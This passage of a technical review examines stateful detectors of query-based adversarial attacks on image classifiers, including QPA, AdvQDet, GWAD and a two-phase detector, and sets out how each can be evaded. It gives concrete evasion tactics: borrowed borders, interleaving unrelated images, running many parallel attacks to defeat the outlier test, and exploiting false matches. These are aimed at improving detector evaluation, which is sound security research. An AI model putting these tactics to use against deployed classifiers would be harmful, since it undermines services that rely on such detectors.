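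DazzlePatch avoids the tuning search of OARS but still needs some feedback. The attacker updates the centre only after queries that the detector missed, so they have to know which ones those were. This is easy with QPA, which rejects the queries it flags. AdvQDet instead returns its stored prediction for the most similar earlier query, so the attacker would have to notice the repeated answer. The best patch size also depends on the detector, and an attacker facing an unknown service would have to find it by trial and error.

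The most direct defence is to crop each query at random and enlarge the result before checking it, which removes much of the borrowed border. In the first run, cropping raised the share of queries AdvQDet flagged from 41% to 56% and cut DazzlePatch's success rate from 21% to 11%. Over all 22 runs, the success rate fell from 75.5% to 49%. Ali and colleagues then strengthened the attack by using 5,000 queries, a smaller centre and 20 different borders for each version of the centre. Its success rate in a single run rose back to 17%. Returning only labels would stop the version they tested, which needs scores, but they suggest that the same disguise could work with a label-only search.

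### What each attack needs, and what would block it

| Attack | What the attacker must know about the detector | Answers needed | Tested against | Likely block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with more noise | Nothing, but must guess a suitable noise level | Soft labels | Blacklight, OSD | Learned features, or a stricter threshold on small images |
| Certifiable attack | Nothing | Hard labels | Blacklight | Matching images at noise of 0.025 |
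| FastDrop | Nothing | Hard labels | Blacklight | Features that ignore lost fine detail |
| Frequency mixup | Nothing | Hard labels | Blacklight | Blacklight's default settings caught most queries in a retest |
| Sparse mask | Bin width and window length | Hard labels | Blacklight | Smoothing, wider bins, random rounding |
| DazzlePatch | A suitable patch size, and which queries were flagged | Soft labels | AdvQDet, QPA | Random cropping |

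Some of the claims that a defense blocks an attack are inferred from how the attacks work. The experiments support the claims that learned features and stricter thresholds block NES and that random cropping blocks DazzlePatch.

A detector that resists one of these attacks may still miss another. Noise in the borders had little effect on AdvQDet's encoder, so the sparse mask would probably not evade it either. Blacklight would probably do worse against DazzlePatch than AdvQDet did. The borrowed borders leave only about half of each image in common with the previous query, which is close to Blacklight's threshold even before Square changes the centre.

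## Do newer detectors withstand adaptive attacks?

Four detectors published since 2024 aim to stop OARS, and each team reports that the attack rarely or never succeeds against its detector. AdvQDet compares single images with a stronger encoder, while the other three look for patterns in a series of queries. In June 2026, Ali and colleagues published a retest of AdvQDet, QPA and a 2025 detector called GWAD. They evaded all three, and the ordinary Square attack was enough to evade QPA and GWAD. The fourth, a two-phase detector by Lee and colleagues, has no known retest by another team.

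### QPA: judging a whole series of queries

An OARS attacker keeps every query just different enough from each stored one, but the run as a whole still contains far more similar images than ordinary traffic does. *Query Provenance Analysis* uses this leftover similarity. Its detector, QPA, works as follows:

1. It computes PIHA's perceptual hash for each new query and measures similarity as the share of hash values that two images have in common.
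2. It links the query to the most similar earlier one, provided that their similarity exceeds a minimum. The designers load 1,000 ordinary images at the start and set the minimum at the 90th percentile of the similarities among them. A query below the minimum stays unconnected.
3. It scores each group of linked queries, called a graph, by adding up the similarities along its links.
4. It applies Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers, to find graphs with unusually high scores.
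5. It passes those graphs to a small neural network, which classifies them by their shape and link strengths. It then rejects queries that belong to a malicious graph.

For example, suppose an attack sends 16 queries, and each one after the first shares 30% of its hash values with the nearest earlier query. A detector that needs half the values to match would miss all of them, but the 15 links, at 0.3 each, give the graph a score of 4.5. Two photographs of the same cat that share 60% of their values score only 0.6.

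The designers ran OARS versions of six attacks against QPA, with 100 images per test. The average success rate was 4.08%, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. On ImageNet, none of the six attacks succeeded on any image. In one NES run, every query stayed below the threshold for a single match, but the graph's score kept rising. The attack stopped after 614 queries because it could not find another direction that QPA accepted.

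QPA performed worst on CIFAR-10, where Square succeeded on 20% of images and QEBA on 18%. Its designers explain that these attacks can finish within ten queries on some images. QPA only evaluates graphs with more than 15 queries, because smaller ones don't have a recognisable shape, and it first reacts after about 20 queries on average.

Ali and colleagues' retest suggests that this initial allowance matters more than the OARS results imply. The OARS version of Square succeeded on 4% of 200 ImageNet images in one run and 7% after five. Unmodified Square, under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, succeeded on 32.5% in one run and 41.5% after five, although QPA flagged about 98% of its queries. If these runs had the same 700-query limit as the others in the study, QPA answered only about 13 queries per image. That was enough because Square's opening stripes fool the classifier on many images almost immediately.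 The OARS version did worse because it uses its first queries for tuning.

When Square changed many squares at a time, QPA let through most of its queries. The similarity between these queries was probably below the minimum for a link, in which case the graph would never have grown large enough for QPA to evaluate.

Ali and colleagues attribute part of QPA's weakness to the choice of distance, since QPA's designers tested only NES under an ℓ∞ limit. In the retest, the ℓ2 version of Square succeeded on 1% of images. That comparison is probably uneven, because the ℓ2 limits of 0.5 and 1.0 look like unscaled distances. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing every value by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of 19.4. The ℓ∞ attack could therefore make changes roughly 20 to 40 times as large in ℓ2 distance, which could explain the gap even if QPA has no special weakness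 to ℓ∞ attacks.

QPA also clears its graphs every 24 hours. Its designers estimate that an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next reset would need 333 days per image. They divide the average length of an undefended attack, 6,721 queries, by the 20.2 queries that QPA answers before it reacts. More than half of that average comes from attacks on MNIST, where NES alone takes 49,570 queries. SurFree needs 167 queries on CIFAR-10 and gets about 45 answers before its first detection, so by the same method it would finish in four days. Square would need under three weeks on ImageNet.

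A large attacker might also defeat the outlier test by running many attacks at once. If m of N graphs have the same high score and the rest score close to zero, Grubbs's statistic is about

√((N − m)/m)

With 1,000 graphs, the statistic is about 32 for a single attack, and the threshold for an outlier is a little over 4. Beyond about 50 simultaneous attacks of similar length, no single graph would stand out. Real scores vary more than this calculation assumes, so 50 is only a rough guide. QPA's designers tried four attacks at once, and QPA still caught at least 94% of the attack queries on average. They also trained the neural network on sequences from the same six attacks used in the tests, so their results are little evidence of how well QPA detects attacks of an unfamiliar shape.

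### AdvQDet: a better comparison of single images

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, still compared single images but tried to make the comparison hard to fool. They added 20 extra inputs, called *prompt tokens*, to the image encoder of CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. Training adjusts only these tokens.

The training uses two kinds of pairs. A clean pair consists of two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops. For an adversarial pair, the team changes both versions by up to 8 levels per pixel value, using a white-box attack, so that the encoder learns to recognise them even after somebody has tried to disguise them. For a pair with encodings a and b, the loss is

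−log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, k)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the encodings k of the other images in the batch. The loss falls as the pair moves together and as unrelated images move apart. Clean and adversarial pairs count equally.

AdvQDet keeps 512 numbers per query in one shared store. It matches a new query to an earlier one when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.95 for small images or 0.90 for large ones. The service then repeats its answer to the earlier query, so the attacker learns nothing new about the classifier.

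None of the six OARS attacks succeeded against AdvQDet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. For ImageNet, zero successes in 100 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence. Ali and colleagues confirmed the result for Square, with no successes on 200 images after five runs. The result is sound for OARS, but OARS spends the few queries that AdvQDet accepts on tuning, which leaves few for the attack itself.

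Wang and colleagues also tested two better-informed attackers. One knows that the detector uses CLIP but doesn't have the trained tokens, and the other has the complete encoder. After each step of the black-box attack, each attacker takes ten white-box steps to reduce the encoder's similarity score between the new image and earlier queries. AdvQDet still flagged one of the first five queries in both tests. The attacker with the complete encoder needed roughly 100 times as many queries for the search to converge.

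These two tests are harder than those most detectors face, but they measure the similarity scores of the first 50 queries and how soon the first alarm comes. An attack can succeed after an early alarm. In the same paper, Blacklight first flagged the OARS version of Boundary on CIFAR-10 after about three queries, and the attack still succeeded on every image.

Ali and colleagues' borrowed-border attack got past AdvQDet, but less often when the detector randomly cropped each query. Cropping reduced success rates by up to 26.5 percentage points, which the abstract reports as 26.5%. This is a relative reduction of about 35%.

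The strengthened attack got around much of the cropping but used more queries on each version of the picture, so its longer run covered only about 250 versions, roughly as many as before. AdvQDet flagged 17% of the queries, compared with 56% before the attack was strengthened. Cropping made the attack about seven times as long but didn't stop it. Ali and colleagues added cropping only to AdvQDet, so its effect on QPA or GWAD is unknown.

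### GWAD: watching how queries change

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) proposes a detector that examines the changes between queries instead of the images themselves. As Ali and colleagues describe it, the detector computes the differences δₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ between consecutive queries xₜ, then the cosine similarity between each difference and the next one. It collects these similarities in a histogram, ideally from 256 queries, and a trained classifier decides whether the histogram looks like an attack, and which one.

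The method should work because different kinds of search leave different histograms. During a binary search, all the queries lie on one line, so the cosine is always 1 or −1. For noisy copies x + σuᵢ of the same image, as in NES, the cosine is

(u₂ − u₁)·(u₃ − u₂) / (‖u₂ − u₁‖ ‖u₃ − u₂‖) ≈ −1/2

In the numerator, the products of different noise patterns nearly cancel and leave −‖u₂‖². Each length in the denominator is about √2 times that of a single pattern, so the ratio is about −1/2. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it nearly always lies between −0.54 and −0.46. Three unrelated photographs should also average about −1/2, but with a much wider spread, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and photographs therefore vary in fewer independent ways. *Mind the Gap* explains the distinct patterns by the same general behaviour of random quantities in high dimensions.

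The noise spread σ cancels out of the formula, so an OARS attacker who widens the noise to get past a similarity check doesn't change the histogram. This probably explains why GWAD resists OARS.

But Ali and colleagues beat GWAD with the ordinary Square attack, changing one square at a time. They tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with up to 8,000 queries each, and filled the detector's history before the search began so that it could react from the start:

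| Largest change per pixel value | History | Attack success | Also within the designers' limit | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 256 queries | 63.8% | 63.7% | 8.7% |
| 0.05 | 256 queries | 99.8% | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 16 queries | 59.0% | 58.9% | 42.4% |
| 0.05 | 16 queries | 99.5% | 1.1% | 36.3% |

GWAD's designers allow an attack to change an image by up to 10% of its ℓ2 norm. Nearly all the successful attacks at 0.01 stay within that limit, so GWAD fails under its designers' own definition of an attack, not just under the looser ℓ∞ limit. Shortening the history made GWAD flag many more queries but hardly reduced the attacks' success rate.

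GWAD also depends on the order in which queries arrive. An attacker could in principle exploit this by placing two unrelated photographs between consecutive attack queries, though Ali and colleagues did not need to try it. Any three consecutive queries would then be unrelated images, as in ordinary traffic, but the attack would need three times as many queries.

### The two-phase detector

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues note that stills from a surveillance camera are as similar to one another as attack queries are. They propose a detector that first collects similar queries, then looks for signs of a search for an adversarial example.

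The first phase resembles Blacklight, with the wider bins and random rounding described earlier. On CIFAR-10, it samples 45 windows from each image and treats the image as similar to earlier ones if more than 33 of its windows have appeared before. It sorts similar queries into groups and passes a group to the second phase once the group has 15 queries.

The second phase uses the classifier's own probabilities. It takes the class that the classifier predicted for the first query in the group and lists the probability of that class for every query in order. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability should drift as the search makes progress. For harmless pictures of the same scene, the designers expect it to vary without a pattern. They check this with the Ljung–Box test, which computes

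Q = n(n + 2) · Σ rₖ² / (n − k), summed over k from 1 to h

where n is the number of queries, rₖ is the correlation between probabilities k places apart, and h is the largest gap considered. A large Q is unlikely if the values are independent. The detector raises the alarm if the chance of so large a Q, the p-value, is below 0.025. For example, with 15 queries and h = 1, the correlation between neighbouring values has to exceed about 0.52 in size.

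Lee and colleagues chose their settings using the Square attack, then tested the detector on the mixed streams of harmless and attack queries described earlier. The detector caught practically all the attack queries. It flagged none of the harmless CIFAR-10 images and 6% of the harmless ImageNet images. The paper defines the detection and false-alarm rates as shares of the flagged queries, which would make the two rates add up to one. The published figures don't, so they must be the usual rates, the shares of attack queries and of harmless queries that the detector flags.

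The detector took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues found that the Square attack needs an average of 17 queries per CIFAR-10 image against an undefended classifier, so many such attacks would finish before the detector identified them.

The adaptive test was much smaller. Two OARS attacks failed on all 20 images from each data set, but with no successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

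They also ran this test against the first phase alone. The second phase can only cancel alarms, so any run of queries that gets past the first phase also gets past the complete detector. Some runs that the first phase would stop will get through too. The complete detector is therefore at least as easy to evade as the first phase, and possibly much easier.

### What an attack on the correlation test would have to do

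Lee and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would have to add too much noise to escape the first phase. But an attacker can instead let the detector group the queries and target the second phase by keeping the probabilities free of any trend.

Some attacks already come close to evading the Ljung–Box test. When an attacker estimates a gradient with NES, each batch consists of copies of the same image with independent noise. The classifier's probabilities for these copies are therefore independent too, and the test should find nothing within the batch. Lee and colleagues' experiments support this. They counted noisy copies of one image as harmless traffic, using Gaussian noise with a spread of 0.1, and the detector flagged none of 100 such sequences on either data set. Noise of 0.1 lies within the range that OARS searches for NES on CIFAR-10. The detector was therefore designed to ignore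 what an NES attacker sends in each batch, and Lee and colleagues did not test it against NES.

The detector did catch HopSkipJump, which also estimates gradients from noisy copies. But the test covered only the first 50 queries, and HopSkipJump begins with a search for the boundary, during which the probability changes steadily.

The trend in an NES attack appears only when the attacker steps from one image to the next. If a group contains two batches of 20 queries and the test compares only neighbouring values (h = 1), the average probability has to shift between the batches by about 1.4 times the scatter within a batch before the correlation typically becomes significant. The first phase forces the attacker to use wider noise, which increases the scatter and makes the trend harder to detect in the second phase. The shifts still add up over a long attack, because the probability of the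 original class has to fall far enough for another class to overtake it.

To hide this longer trend, an attacker would have to do at least one of the following:

- **Keep groups small.** The detector doesn't test a group of fewer than 15 queries. The implementation also keeps at most 51 filters for groups and discards the least recently updated ones, so other groups of similar images might push the attack's group out.
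- **Dilute the trend.** Extra noisy copies of earlier images, mixed in with the real queries, would weaken the correlation between neighbours, although every extra copy costs a query.
- **Make the tracked class uninformative.** The test follows the class of the group's first query. If that query belonged to a class that plays no part in the attack, its probability might stay close to zero throughout.

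Unlike OARS, an attack that uses class probabilities could also run the Ljung–Box test before each step, without waiting for a rejection, because the attacker sees the same numbers as the defender. An attacker who sees only labels could not run this test.

None of the papers discussed here reports an attack on the correlation test. *Adversarial Markov Games* (2023) describes a general method that might apply to it, in which an attacker uses reinforcement learning to adjust the attack's settings and its evasive measures together, based on how the model and its defences respond. It is unclear whether any of these ideas would be practical, since each also slows the search.

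### The replication gap

Feng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues disagree about whether OARS beats Blacklight on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues reran OARS as part of their tests of AdvQDet, which gives a third set of results. These are the success rates against Blacklight:

| Attack | Images | Feng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 82% | 100% | 0% |
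| Boundary | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet | 50% | 93% | 35% |
| Boundary | ImageNet | 38% | 37% | 55% |

Two teams agree that OARS beats Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so Lee and colleagues' result is the outlier. QPA's designers also list OARS results for Blacklight and PIHA, but these do not count as a further replication because they probably come from Feng and colleagues' earlier paper. All 36 figures for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the celebrity portraits are identical in the two papers, and new runs on randomly chosen images would be unlikely to reproduce every figure exactly.

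The attacks in Lee and colleagues' tests needed many queries even without a detector. Boundary needed 30,000 to 35,000, compared with about 590 in Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and about 600 in tests by QPA's designers. HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000, compared with 265 and about 1,250 in the same two sets of tests. In Feng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, OARS made Boundary use about five times as many queries. At that rate, an attack that needed 30,000 queries to begin with would need 150,000, three times Lee and colleagues' limit.

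A strict distortion limit could produce such slow attacks. Lee and colleagues write in their discussion that OARS can generate adversarial examples, but only by adding substantial noise. This suggests that some attacks recorded as failures did produce misclassified images, but the images differed too much from the originals to count as successes.

Their copy of Blacklight also flagged an unusually large share of the harmless queries on ImageNet, 42%, whereas QPA's designers measured a false positive rate of about 0.1% for Blacklight on that dataset. Camera stills made up only 29% of the harmless queries, so even if the copy flagged every still, it must also have flagged nearly a fifth of the ordinary photographs.

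The CIFAR-10 test therefore gives almost no evidence about the new detector, because the same attacks could not beat an older and weaker one. The ImageNet test is more informative. OARS beat Blacklight on 7 of 20 images with HopSkipJump and 11 of 20 with Boundary, but never beat the first phase of the new detector. If the two defences were equally strong, a gap of 7 to 0 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the successful Boundary runs against Blacklight took 41,000 queries on average. A detector that made them use a quarter more queries would push the average past the 50,000 limit, so OARS may have failed against the new detector only because it ran out of queries.

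### False alarms on similar harmless images

A detector that relies on similarity will flag some customers who send similar pictures for ordinary reasons. The 31% and 42% false positive rates that Lee and colleagues measured for Blacklight are extreme, but QPA's designers found a similar problem when they submitted the frames of 100 videos of people's faces as separate queries. Blacklight flagged 31.7% of the frames and PIHA flagged 23.7%, but QPA flagged only 0.23%. QPA's designers explain that harmless frames form many scattered clusters as the camera angle and light change, while an attack forms one dense cluster.

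When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight's settings to maximise its accuracy, the false alarms disappeared, but the share of attack queries it caught fell from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet. Hooda and colleagues analyse this trade-off between false alarms and detection. The second phase of the new detector is meant to avoid it by using information other than similarity.

The evidence that the detector avoids false alarms on harmless camera footage is mixed. In the large test, Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills, which removed any trend over time and so made the second phase's task easier. The detector also flagged none of the 100 sequences of successive stills, nearly all of which had set off Blacklight. That is better evidence, but the result depends on the camera. Daylight fades gradually, and a slow vehicle can take many frames to cross the picture, so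 a classifier's probabilities may drift for harmless reasons. Frequent stills would show more of this drift than stills taken minutes apart.

Repeated testing could also cause false alarms. At a threshold of 0.025, the test should flag about 2.5% of sequences that have no trend. If a fixed camera sends one still a minute and the detector tests the group after each one, it runs 1,440 tests a day. On average, about 36 of them would raise an alarm if the threshold works as intended.

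AdvQDet has a different problem, because it can confuse pictures of different things. Wang and colleagues tested it on German traffic signs but did not report how often it flagged harmless ones. Ali and colleagues measured how often a sign matched an image of a different sign, using between 60 and 720 images of each:

| Sign | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
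| Bump ahead | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Pedestrians | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

The right-hand column is fairer because Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 for these small images. Even so, nearly three quarters of the 80 signs matched some other sign. At 0.90, their threshold for large images, 58% of great white shark photographs in ImageNet matched another class, as did 30% of grey whales and 6% of lemons. In a collection of skin photographs, 97% of images of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, matched a non-cancerous class.

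These errors are more serious for AdvQDet than for a detector that refuses queries, because AdvQDet answers with its stored prediction for the similar image. A customer could submit a photograph of a carcinoma and receive the prediction for somebody else's harmless mole. When a person walks into a camera's view, the service may repeat its prediction for the empty scene.

An attacker might exploit false matches by submitting a harmless picture that resembles the target, then the unchanged target. If the two match, the target gets the harmless picture's label. None of the tests above included this attack. Random answers to colliding queries have the same flaw. Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining the prompt tokens on each data set may reduce false matches.

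### How to test a detector

Ali and colleagues draw five requirements from their retests. They recommend that designers:

1. Measure how often the detector flags harmless images.
2. Test under an ℓ∞ limit, so that the results do not depend on one measure of distance.
3. Restart each attack several times with new random choices, because the service has to clear its store from time to time.
4. Try several realistic distortion limits.
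5. Design an attack specifically to get past the detector.

According to Ali and colleagues, the original evaluations of QPA, GWAD and AdvQDet did not include restarts. At the same distortion limit, restarts raised the success rate of the borrowed-border attack by 20 percentage points on QPA and 18 on AdvQDet. Reporting attack success after a single run therefore overstates the robustness of a detector that discards old queries.

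The fifth requirement is the most demanding. All four teams relied mainly on OARS as their adaptive attack, but it was built to defeat a fixed threshold on single pairs of images. A detector that judges whole sequences, or refuses nearly every query from the start, can defeat OARS without being secure, as QPA's result with the ordinary Square attack shows. Wang and colleagues came closest to meeting this requirement by testing against an attacker who has the complete encoder.

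The problem with Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test suggests a sixth requirement, that designers run their adaptive attack against an older detector that others have already beaten. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new detector is no evidence that the new detector is strong.
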